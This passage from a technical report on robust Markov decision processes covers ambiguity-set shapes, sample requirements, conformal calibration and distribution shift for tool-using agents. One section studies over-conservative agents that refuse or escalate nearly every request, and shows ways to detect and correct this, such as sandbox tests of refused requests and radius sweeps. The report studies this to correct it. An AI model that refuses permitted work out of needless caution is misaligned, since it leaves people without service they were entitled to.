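With $p=0.8$ for both calls, the best policy earns 0.16 and the rectangular planner guarantees 0.10, so the price of rectangularity is at most 0.06. One ordinary planning run is enough to establish this bound. If the bound is too small to matter, the designer can stop the analysis. If it is large, trying other kernels may lower it, and a parametric model becomes worth the effort.

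The fourth step needs someone who knows the service. The share could change from 0.8 to 0.2 within moments if the provider abandoned a faulty release and sent most traffic back to the old version, although the assumption of fixed routing excludes this. If such a rollback could happen between the two calls, the developers were wrong to treat $p$ as fixed and should plan with 0.04.

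## Choosing the shape and size of the set from data

The routing example assumed that the share $p$ lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Developers usually have to derive such a range from logs. If an action has more than two possible outcomes, they also have to choose the set's shape, because there are several ways to measure how far a row of probabilities lies from the nominal row.

### Six shapes

Let $\hat p$ be the nominal row for one state and action, $p$ a candidate row and $\rho$ the radius. For each shape, the table gives the condition $p$ must meet and whether $p$ can assign positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $\hat p$.

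| Shape | Condition on $p$ | Outcomes with nominal probability zero |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $l(s')\le p(s')\le u(s')$ for each $s'$ | Possible where $u(s')>0$ |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le\rho$ | Possible |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$ | Impossible |
| Chi-square | $\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$ | Impossible |
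| Wasserstein | $W(p,\hat p)\le\rho$ | Possible |
| Finite list | $p$ is the row of a listed model | Possible if a listed model includes them |

Intervals are the easiest to explain to someone who knows the service, since each outcome has its own lower and upper limit. Total variation is half the L1 distance, and its radius is how much probability the adversary can move. The backup worked by hand earlier used an L1 radius of 0.4, or 0.2 in total variation.

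The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability moves. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, define it by

$$W_q(p,\hat p)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\sum_{x,y}d(x,y)^q\,\pi(x,y)\Big)^{1/q},$$

written here for finitely many states. Here $\pi$ is a plan for rearranging one distribution into the other, $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that the plan carries between states $x$ and $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them. Suppose $q=1$, the radius is 0.2 and the nominal outcome is a prompt reply. If a slow reply is at distance 1, a timeout at distance 2 and a deleted file at distance 10, the adversary can make the slow reply happen with probability 0.2, or the timeout with 0.1, or the deletion with 0.02. The designer has to supply these distances. If every pair of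 different states is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance with $q=1$ is the same as total variation.

### Failures that the nominal model rules out

If $\hat p(s')=0$ and $p(s')>0$, the KL divergence is infinite because it contains the logarithm of a number divided by zero, so the set excludes the row $p$ at any finite radius. The same is true of chi-square, which divides by $\hat p(s')$.

The shapes also differ for rare outcomes. Suppose a call either succeeds or fails, and the designer chooses each radius so that a nominal failure probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.2. This requires a radius of 0.1 for total variation, 0.044 for KL and 0.111 for chi-square. With these radii, the worst-case failure probabilities for other nominal values are as follows.

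| Nominal failure probability | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters for failures that never occurred in training. If a simulated tool never returned a malformed reply, a nominal model built from observed frequencies gives malformed replies probability zero. A policy that is robust over a KL or chi-square ball around that model is no better prepared for them than an ordinary policy.

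Yet a failure's absence from the logs is only weak evidence that it cannot happen. After $n$ calls without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 calls and 0.3% after 1,000. Designers who want a KL ball can give every conceivable failure a small nominal probability, which the adversary can increase. In the table, the adversary raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.021.

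Another option is the Burg distance, which exchanges $p$ and $\hat p$ in the KL formula. *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* (Ramani, 2023) studies this distance among others. It stays finite when $p$ includes outcomes that have zero probability under $\hat p$. A Burg ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary give such outcomes a total probability of up to $1-e^{-\rho}$, which is about 4.9% for $\rho=0.05$.

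Total variation has the opposite weakness, because it treats every state as a possible next state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the worst case that makes this visible. For nonnegative next-state values $v$, it is

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min\{v(s'),\alpha\}-\rho\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}v(s')\big)\Big\},$$

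where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest value to the highest. The last term contains the lowest value over all states, including those that the action could never reach. In the hand-worked backup, the next states had values of 10, 5 and 0, and the worst case was 5.5. If the model also contains a state worth $-50$, in which the agent has deleted a customer's database, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability there, and the worst case falls to $-4.5$. It would do so even if the action were rereading a note. The corresponding formula for chi-square depends only on averages and variances under $\hat p$, so the deleted database has no effect on it unless the nominal model can reach it.

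A designer who uses total variation should therefore list the states each action could lead to and restrict the ball to distributions over those states. Someone who understands the software has to write the list, because copying it from the logs would again exclude unseen failures. No set, whatever its shape, can include a failure for which the model has no state, such as a duplicate payment that nobody thought of.

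### Finite lists of models

Developers often think in scenarios rather than distances. For example, a service may be running normally, suffering an outage, or enforcing stricter rate limits after a release. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues) represents these scenarios as a finite list of MDPs with the same states, actions and decision times. Each model $m$ has its own rewards, transition probabilities and starting distribution.

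A list is a coupled set, since choosing a model fixes every row at once. It can include a failure that appears in no log without also letting that failure strike independently in every state. Each model also has a weight $\lambda_m$, which can come from data or from expert judgment. The planner can maximize either the weighted value or the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\sum_m\lambda_m R(\pi,P^m)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\min_m R(\pi,P^m).$$

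The weights affect only the first of these objectives.

Lists are convenient for checking an existing policy, which takes one ordinary evaluation per model. Finding the best policy for the weighted problem is NP-hard when policies choose one action for each state and time, even if each model alone is easy to solve. Steimle and colleagues developed a branch-and-bound method, which discards groups of policies that cannot be optimal. In tests on machine-maintenance problems, it solved instances that earlier methods could not. They also found that the benefit of considering several models tends to grow with the variation among them. If the models are quite similar, planning with their average parameters can be nearly optimal and is worth trying before a special algorithm.

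### How much data each distance requires

The choice of distance also affects how many observations a planner needs to find a good robust policy. Chen and colleagues consider a planner that can sample every state-action pair equally often from the nominal environment. It estimates $\hat p$ from these samples and then runs robust value iteration with a fixed radius $\rho$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, an ordinary MDP needs

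$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. A robust MDP with total variation balls needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$, the robust problem with a total variation ball needs one-twentieth as many samples as the ordinary problem. The upper and lower bounds for total variation match over nearly the whole range of radii, so a better algorithm could not reduce the requirement much. Chi-square balls increase the requirement, to about 100 times that of the ordinary problem at $\rho=1$. At $\rho=0.2$, the known upper and lower bounds put the factor between about 21 and 46.

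We can derive the reason for the total variation result from the Bellman equation. At every step the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$, so a good state's advantage doesn't last long. The difference between the highest and lowest robust values is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$, which is 4.8 in this example, whereas in an ordinary problem it can reach 100. Sampling errors in $\hat p$ therefore do less harm.

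Chi-square balls are more sensitive to such errors because their shape depends on $\hat p$. Observing one failure in 1,000 calls instead of none raises the worst-case failure probability in the table above from 0 to 0.012 for the chi-square ball, but only from 0.1 to 0.101 for the total variation ball.

These results don't establish that total variation is the better choice, because the error $\varepsilon$ is measured against the robust value for a radius the designer has already fixed. Even if that radius makes the set far too large, a planner can quickly find a nearly optimal policy for it.

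For KL balls, the known bounds depend on the probability of the rarest possible transition. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) lists two results for algorithms that do not store a model. The better one grows with $1/p_{\min}^3$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. If some failure has probability 0.001, that factor is at least a billion. These are upper bounds, so the actual requirement could be much lower.

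Jiao and Li also show that a planner can learn a robust policy for total variation balls from a single log of an agent's behavior, without a simulator. Their algorithm imitates the adversary by redirecting some of the observed high-value transitions to a fixed state. The number of samples it needs is inversely proportional to how often the log visits its rarest state-action pair. If that pair accounts for one step in 10,000, the log must be very long, even if it covers common situations well.

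### From a sample to a guarantee

Suppose a designer has chosen a shape and wants a radius that supports a promise about the agent's return. As explained earlier, if the set $\mathcal P$ contains the true kernel $P^0$, a policy $\pi$ earns at least its robust value $z(\pi)$, because $P^0$ is one of the kernels in the minimum. The same argument covers all policies at once, so for a set built from data

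$$\Pr\big(R(\pi,P^0)\ge z(\pi)\text{ for every }\pi\big)\ \ge\ \Pr\big(P^0\in\mathcal P\big).$$

The guarantee is usable because it holds for every $\pi$. The planner picks its policy with the same data that produced the set and tends to pick one that looks better on those data than it really is, but the inequality covers whichever policy it picks.

For a rectangular set, $P^0$ belongs to $\mathcal P$ only if every true row lies in the set for its own state and action. With 1,000 state-action pairs and a separate 95% interval for each, about 50 intervals could miss the true row. The usual remedy is a union bound. If each interval misses with probability at most $0.05/1000$, the probability that any misses is at most 0.05, even if the errors are related.

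Take a tool that succeeded in 90 of 100 logged calls. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of any bounded quantity, gives a lower limit on its success rate that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $n=100$, the limit is $0.9-0.12=0.78$. With a union bound over 1,000 pairs, $\delta$ becomes 0.00005 and the limit is $0.9-0.22=0.68$.

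Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary when each call either succeeds or fails. The exact binomial limit is the success rate at which 90 or more successes in 100 calls has probability exactly $\delta$. The table compares the two limits and shows what they imply for a task that needs ten successful calls, if the adversary sets every call's success rate to the lower limit.

| Method | Success rate of one call | Ten calls in a row |
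|---|---|---|
| Nominal estimate | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Exact binomial, one pair | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Hoeffding, one pair | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Exact binomial, 1,000 pairs | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 pairs | 0.68 | 0.02 |

If handing the task to a human is worth 0.10, an agent that relies on the exact limit for one pair attempts the task, while an agent that relies on Hoeffding's limit, computed from the same log, hands it over. The exact limit doubles the guarantee without more data, but the union bound lowers it by more than that gain.

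The union bound is unnecessary if the 1,000 pairs all call the same tool and the tool's reliability does not depend on when in the task it is called. All 100,000 logged calls can then be used to estimate a single success rate. If 90% of them succeeded, Hoeffding's limit is 0.896, and the guarantee for ten calls rises to 0.33. The parametric models described in the previous section gain much of their advantage by pooling data like this. Developers can check the assumption by comparing success rates across stages of the task.

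### Rows with many outcomes

A success rate is one number, but a row over many next states can be wrong in many ways. Russel and Petrik give the standard L1 radius for a row with $n$ observations as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

The factor $2^S$ comes from a union bound over all groups of next states. With 200 states, five actions, 100 observations per pair and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 1.72. The distance between two distributions is at most 2, so this set excludes almost nothing. Reducing the radius to 0.4 would take about 1,860 observations per pair.

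Knowing which outcomes are possible shrinks the set far more than additional logs do. If each action can lead to only four known next states, $2^S$ becomes $2^4$ and the radius falls to 0.50 with the original 100 observations. In their experiments, Russel and Petrik made Hoeffding sets less conservative by treating any transition absent from the data as impossible. This assumption is convenient for a benchmark, but it excludes the unseen failures discussed above.

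A similar calculation applies to the choice between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. In the two-tool example, limiting the tools' combined deterioration gave a better guarantee than letting both deteriorate by the full amount. But suppose the data show only that each tool's row is within an L1 distance of 0.2 of its estimate. A shared budget must then be at least 0.4 to cover the case where both errors reach 0.2, and the adversary may apply all 0.4 to one tool. With this budget, the agent guarantees 6.5 by choosing each tool with probability 0.5. With separate limits of 0.2, it guarantees the same 6.5 by using only one tool.

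Ramani proves more generally that sa-rectangular sets are the least conservative within a family of s-rectangular sets sized to give the same finite-sample guarantee. A shared budget helps when developers have evidence about the total deterioration, such as a common server, but not when they build the budget from separate limits.

### A valid set can leave out the true kernel

Containing the true kernel is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. Suppose the developers of the tool with 90 successes put only one value in the set, 0.836, the exact 95% limit before rounding. The true success rate is almost certainly different, but the agent's guarantee still holds whenever the true rate is above 0.836, because a more reliable tool can only help the agent. The set needs only one sufficiently bad member, and including better ones doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

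With more than two outcomes, "sufficiently bad" depends on the value of each next state. Russel and Petrik use this in a Bayesian method called RSVF. It starts from a posterior, a probability distribution over kernels that combines prior beliefs with the data. For known next-state values $v$, the planner can compute a low percentile of the expected next value $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$ under the posterior. An ambiguity set is safe for $v$ if it contains a row whose expected next value is no higher than that percentile.

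The difficulty is that the values depend on the set, and the set depends on the values. RSVF therefore alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at the values.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains a sufficiently bad row for every list of values tried so far. The ball's center may move away from the average row.
3. Solve the robust MDP for these balls, which gives new values.
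4. Stop if the balls are also safe for the new values. Otherwise add those values to the list and repeat.

The loop may not end, so the implementation switches to Bayesian credible sets after 100 rounds. A credible set is an L1 ball around the average row, just large enough to contain the true row with a chosen posterior probability. To find the radius, the planner draws rows from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the average and takes the distance at the percentile matching that probability.

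Russel and Petrik compared these methods on small problems in which they knew the true kernel. In one, an action led to five states worth 1 to 5. Averaged over 200 simulated datasets, RSVF gave the tightest estimates of the return, followed by credible sets and then Hoeffding sets. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, they used a prior with little information, and credible sets were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, while RSVF was much better. In a population model with an informative prior, credible sets had a larger advantage over Hoeffding sets, and RSVF again did best.

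In the two full MDPs, no robust method's guaranteed return ever exceeded what the agent earned, although the chosen confidence levels allowed this in 5% or 10% of cases. Even the tightest sets were therefore larger than necessary. The experiments measured the gap between each guaranteed return and the best possible return, rather than how well the resulting policies performed.

The RSVF guarantee is Bayesian. Given the data and the prior, the policy probably performs at least as well as the guaranteed level. Unlike Hoeffding sets, RSVF does not guarantee that the method would succeed in 95% of repeated datasets for any fixed true kernel. The proof relies on treating the data, and hence the robust values, as fixed. The guarantee can fail if the prior gives outages too little weight.

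### Aiming at the percentile directly

If the goal is a return that the agent will probably achieve, a planner can optimize it without asking for a set that contains the true kernel. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the Bayesian percentile criterion, which chooses the policy and its promised return together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\qquad\text{such that}\qquad\Pr\big(R(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

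Here $\tilde P$ is a kernel drawn from the posterior, and $\delta$ is typically 0.05. The criterion is NP-hard to optimize, so planners usually solve a robust MDP instead, whose value is a lower bound on the best $y$.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how loose that bound can be. In their example, an action has three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and $-1$, and the posterior is roughly what one would have after seeing them 10, 10 and 1 times. At 80% confidence, a credible set with an L1 radius of 0.277 guarantees a return of 0.025. They report a percentile of 0.17 for the return itself, and an exact calculation gives about 0.15. Either figure is at least six times the set's guarantee.

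The two good outcomes cause most of the gap. Their probabilities are the most uncertain, so they determine the radius, but shifting probability from one to the other does no harm because they earn the same reward. The adversary can still use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely.

The problem gets worse as the number of next states grows. If an action has 100 possible next states and the posterior is roughly normal, an elliptical region that contains 80% of the posterior must extend about 10.5 standard deviations in every direction. But the 20th percentile of the expected next value is only 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

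Lobo and colleagues therefore replace the inner minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a percentile:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'}\tilde p_{sa}(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big].$$

$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the level that the bracketed quantity reaches with probability $1-\alpha$ under the posterior. The planner estimates it from posterior samples without constructing a set. Value iteration still converges, and the result is still a lower bound on the percentile criterion. The sets this method uses implicitly have a radius that provably does not grow with the number of states once there is enough data. To cover all pairs at once, a designer still needs a small $\alpha$ in each backup, as with a union bound.

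### Calibrating the radius on held-out data

Formulas such as Hoeffding's assume that the nominal model consists of observed frequencies, so they don't apply to a neural network that predicts the next state. Developers can instead measure the network's errors on data kept out of training, and conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the common "split" version, which trains a model on one part of the data and calibrates it on another.

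The developers compute an error score for each of $n$ held-out cases, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and use the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the radius. With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the radius is the 95th score. The next case then falls within the radius with probability at least 95%, however good or bad the model is. This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With fewer than 19 cases, no finite radius gives 95% coverage.

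An ordinary conformal set is built to cover the next outcome, not the probabilities of outcomes that an ambiguity set is supposed to cover. If a tool fails on 4% of calls, a set containing only "success" covers 96% of outcomes but gives no protection against failure. Misses also accumulate, so a set with 95% coverage per step covers every step of a ten-step task about 60% of the time if the misses are independent, and possibly only half the time if they are not.

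Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, applied conformal calibration to a robot that plans from camera images. The robot uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change. The images don't show friction or mass, so the same movement may slide an egg onto a plate or flip it over. To account for this uncertainty, the method puts a KL ball around each prediction and lets an adversary choose the worst prediction in it. It also excludes scenes unlike any in the training data, because the world model can assign high probability to a physically impossible scene. They calibrate the resulting set on held-out data.

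On a real robot arm, a safety filter based on this set reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When the robot used the same predictions to choose among candidate movements, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. These results show that calibrated sets can work with learned models too large for exact planning. But excluding unfamiliar scenes also prevents the adversary from choosing a kind of failure that the robot has never seen.

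Calibration is easy to lose when developers also tune the radius for performance. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to set a Wasserstein radius for each day's investment in 20 stocks. The target coverage was 90%, but coverage on later data was only 76% because training also rewarded small radii and good returns. Without the calibration term, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. Guo suggests a final conformal adjustment where coverage matters. The learned radius was on average about a third smaller than a well-chosen fixed one, but the fixed radius earned slightly more (27.5% a year versus 26.3%).

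Held-out errors can also show that the set has the wrong center or shape. If a simulator consistently underestimates how long a tool takes, a ball centered on its predictions must be large just to contain the true distribution. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses such systematic errors to shift and reshape a Wasserstein ball before setting its radius. This improved decisions in synthetic tests and in planning for power outages. The method is for single decisions and doesn't address how errors compound over a sequence.

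*Which Directions Matter?* (2026) calibrates the radius to how often the robust solution holds up out of sample, instead of how often the set contains the truth. The first measure is closer to what a deployed agent's operators want to know. As in RSVF, the reasoning is that a solution can be safe even when the set misses the truth.

### What data from the old environment leave out

Every method above measures only estimation error in the environment that produced the data. Ramani proves that if the radii shrink to zero as the sample grows, the robust policy's return approaches the best possible return in that environment. This is useful if the agent will work there, but the set eventually excludes almost every other environment. After 900,000 successes in a million calls, Hoeffding's 95% lower limit on the success rate is 0.899. If the next release reduces the rate to 0.8, the guarantee fails,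 and collecting more calls before the release would only have narrowed the set.

Conformal calibration has the same limit, because calls before and after a release are not exchangeable. A Bayesian set can account for change only if the developers include it in the model that produces the posterior.

The designer therefore needs a separate allowance for shift. For total variation and Wasserstein balls, this allowance can be added to the one for estimation error. If the old kernel's row lies within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, and the new row lies within $\Delta$ of the old one, then the new row lies within $\epsilon+\Delta$ of the estimate. KL and chi-square radii can't be added this way. In the example with 90 successes, the exact lower limit for one pair is 0.84. If a release can lower the success rate by up to 0.10, the limit becomes 0.74, and the guarantee for ten calls falls from 0.17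 to 0.05.

Past releases are the natural evidence for $\Delta$. If developers have measured the fall in success rate at each of 19 earlier releases, and the next release is exchangeable with those, the chance that it brings a larger fall than any of them is at most one in 20. With only five earlier releases, the largest fall gives a limit with just 83% confidence. The sample size is the number of releases, so a million calls logged under one version provide little evidence about the effect of a new version. If the agent's own behavior causes the changes, $\Delta$ also depends on its policy, and falls measured under an earlier policy may be a poor guide.

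For a service with no history, or a failure with no precedent, developers have to ask people who know the system what could go wrong and how badly. They can use the answers to set an upper limit on an outcome's probability or to add another model to a finite list. Recording this judgment separately from the statistical radius is useful because more logged data justifies shrinking only the radius, which allows for estimation error.

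## Recognizing and correcting an over-conservative policy

Every allowance for estimation error or future change makes the ambiguity set larger and the agent more cautious, until at some size the agent stops being useful. The set may contain environments that cannot occur, in which case a smaller set fixes the problem. If the set is reasonable, the policy may still be too cautious because the objective treats the worst environment in the set as certain. Correcting this requires an objective other than the plain worst case.

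### Signs of too much caution

The most visible sign of an over-conservative policy is an agent that refuses or escalates nearly every request. A high rate alone is weak evidence, because a human may handle those requests better. Developers learn more by running the nominal policy on a sample of refused requests in a sandbox. If it resolves 190 out of 200, the refusals are not protecting anyone from a common danger.

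Some agents refuse actions because their training method implies an ambiguity set that nobody specified. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) examines agents that learn from a fixed log of past behavior. A classic way to make these agents pessimistic is equivalent to a robust MDP in which any action missing from the log may earn any reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The agent plans for the worst case, $-r_{\max}$, so it avoids every action missing from the log, including harmless ones.

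Another sign of an over-conservative policy is a robust value far below every average return the developers have observed. They should use averages because a single failed request earns 0 even in a good environment. They should also compare the worst case computed for a policy the planner rejected with that policy's results in a pilot. Returns from an agent that always refuses can't reveal the problem, because they exactly match what the planner guaranteed. If the computed worst case for the rejected policy is 0 per request and each of 20 pilot weeks averaged above 8, the developers should re-examine the ambiguity set. The set may still be appropriate, though, because 20 weeks can easily miss a rare bad one.

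The most direct evidence that a policy is over-conservative is a worst-case kernel that no expert considers possible. Such kernels often result from broken links between states or loose statistical bounds, both discussed above. But an expert may instead say that the kernel is possible but unlikely. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's control policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative, even if that wind sometimes occurs. Removing it from the ambiguity set would hide a real danger, so the designer should reconsider the objective instead.

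### Sweeping the radius

Suppose an agent can act on a request immediately, hedge by checking each step against a second source, or refuse. Its return depends on whether the service it uses is working normally.

| Policy | Normal conditions | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 0 |
| Hedge | 9 | 1 |
| Refuse | 2 | 2 |

In the nominal model, a request meets an outage with probability 0.1. The ambiguity set contains every probability within a radius $\rho$ of 0.1. No policy here does better during an outage than in normal conditions, so the worst case is always the highest probability in the set. Planning with a series of radii gives the following results.

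| Radius | Highest outage probability | Act, worst case | Hedge, worst case | Refuse, worst case | Robust choice | Its nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.2 | 2 | Act | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 7 | 6.6 | 2 | Act | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.2 | 2 | Hedge | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 | Hedge | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | Refuse | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Refuse | 2 |

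Developers plot each policy with its nominal return on the horizontal axis and its worst-case return on the vertical axis. They should compute every worst case over the same fixed test set, because any policy's guarantee over its own planning set falls as that set grows. Guarantees at different radii therefore do not show which policy protects better. If the test set includes the case where an outage is certain, acting lies at (9, 0), hedging at (8.2, 1) and refusing at (2, 2).

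The slope between neighboring points shows how much nominal return the agent gives up for each unit of worst-case return it gains. Moving from acting to hedging gives up 0.8 in nominal return and gains 1 in the worst case. Moving from hedging to refusing gains another 1 but gives up 6.2. Unless that second gain is unusually valuable, the developers should keep the radius below 0.775, the value at which the planner starts to refuse. A guarantee that stays flat as the radius grows also suggests that the policy is too conservative. Here it stays at 2 from 0.775 onward, because the agent no longer takes any action with an uncertain outcome.

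The sweep can stop at the radius beyond which nothing changes. For a KL ball, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) identifies this radius as $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. At that radius the adversary can send the agent with certainty to any next state the nominal model allows, and the task becomes finding the path whose worst outcome is least bad. The limit is 2.3 if the rarest outcome has probability 0.1, and 6.9 if it has probability 0.001.

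Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made trained robot controllers more robust by having them plan against an adversary that shifts each predicted state by up to a set distance, the radius. They started with a radius of 0.01 and raised it until performance in the unmodified simulator collapsed. They then made the controller stop looking ahead sooner where its learned models disagreed, and repeated the process until they gained no more robustness. On the simulated Hopper with a changed torso mass, larger radii helped at first, results were stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and performance had declined by the time the radius reached 0.12. They chose 0.06. When results plateau like this, the exact radius within the plateau hardly matters.

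Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust Decision-Making Under Risk and Ambiguity*, ran a more systematic sweep on a well-known problem in economics. Each month a maintenance manager either services a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces the engine at a fixed cost. The manager doesn't know the distribution of monthly mileage, so they build KL sets from data at a confidence level $\omega$, where 0 means trusting the estimate and 1 means allowing any distribution. More cautious policies replace the engine later. At 75,000 miles, the nominal policy keeps the old engine with probability 25%, compared with 43% for the $\omega=0.95$ policy.

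In the same study, the nominal policy does about 14% worse than predicted if true usage follows the worst case of the 0.95 set. But the policy for $\omega=0.95$ beats the nominal one only when true usage is at least as bad as the worst case of the 0.5 set. Developers can ask an expert whether a shift that large is plausible, which is an easier question than what the radius should be.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then covered the possible usage distributions with a grid, drew 100 datasets of 55 observations at each grid point, and planned with each dataset at 11 confidence levels. A level of 0.36 gave the best worst-case performance across the grid, 0.1 gave the smallest maximum regret, and 0 gave the best average performance. The usual 0.95 was therefore too cautious even for someone who cares only about the worst case. This may be partly because the rectangular sets ignore the fact that mileage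 follows the same distribution whatever the odometer reads. Blesch and Eisenhauer also raised the costs above their empirical estimates to make mileage matter more, so the 0.36 figure shouldn't be carried over to other problems.

Sometimes a sweep shows that robustness adds little. In one comparison by Goyal and Grand-Clement, planning with an s-rectangular set raised the worst-case return only from 85.46 to 86.62 at the largest of three radii. Developers should also vary the size of the shift they test against. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 robust learning methods and 273 disturbance settings. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of shift a method targets did not reliably predict where it did well.

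### Breaking ties without giving up the guarantee

Before replacing the worst-case objective, a designer can check whether several policies have the same worst-case return. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action gets there with an unknown probability $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, and the other with probability $2\xi$. If $\xi=0$, neither action succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. The robust objective therefore gives no reason to prefer the second action, even though it is better for every positive $\xi$. At $\xi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, its return is 6.21, compared with 4.50 for the first.

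Abate and colleagues therefore look for a worst-case optimal policy that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and their algorithm takes only slightly longer than ordinary robust value iteration. This correction does not lower the worst-case return, but it only helps when several policies tie for the best worst-case return. Refusing is the only policy in the three-policy table that guarantees 2, so the agent would still refuse.

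### Regret and averages

Minimax regret compares the agent with the best it could have done in each environment:

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big].$$

The difference in brackets is the regret of $\pi$ under $P$. An environment where every policy does badly produces little regret, so it has little influence on the choice of policy.

Averaging, which the report has already used for finite lists of models, replaces the minimum with an expectation over a distribution $\mu$ of kernels:

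$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P)\big].$$

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, use this objective because they consider worst-case analysis overly pessimistic.

In the next table, the ambiguity set has two members, normal conditions and an outage, and the outage has a 10% chance in the last column.

| Policy | Worst return | Regret, normal | Regret, outage | Largest regret | Average return |
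|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **9** |
| Hedge | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 8.2 |
| Refuse | **2** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Refusing is best under the worst-case criterion, hedging is best under minimax regret, and acting is best on average. All three calculations are correct, so the choice of criterion has to depend on the facts about the deployment.

Acting is right if the agent handles many small requests, a failure does no harm beyond the lost return, and the developers have good evidence about how often outages happen. Rough evidence is enough, because acting has the highest average return whenever the outage probability is below 50%. Hedging has the highest average return between 50% and 87.5%. It is also sensible when nobody can justify an estimate of the outage probability and the operators are accountable for missed opportunities as well as failures. Refusing is right if an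 outage is nearly certain, or if a return below 2 would do damage that later successes cannot repair, such as breaking a safety limit.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent never uses can change its choice. Suppose the developers add a backup service that earns 10 during an outage and 0 otherwise. The best possible return in an outage rises from 2 to 10, so the largest regrets become 10 for acting, 9 for hedging, 8 for refusing and 10 for the backup. An agent that must pick a single policy now refuses, although hedging and refusing earn the same as before. Designers who use regret should therefore decide carefully which policies count as real alternatives.

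Regret is also harder to compute, since each kernel has its own best policy. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a Bellman equation for the regret of a policy in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Its dynamic programming method finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret when the uncertainties in different states are independent. When they are coupled, it trades solution quality against computing time.

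### Quantiles and acceptable returns

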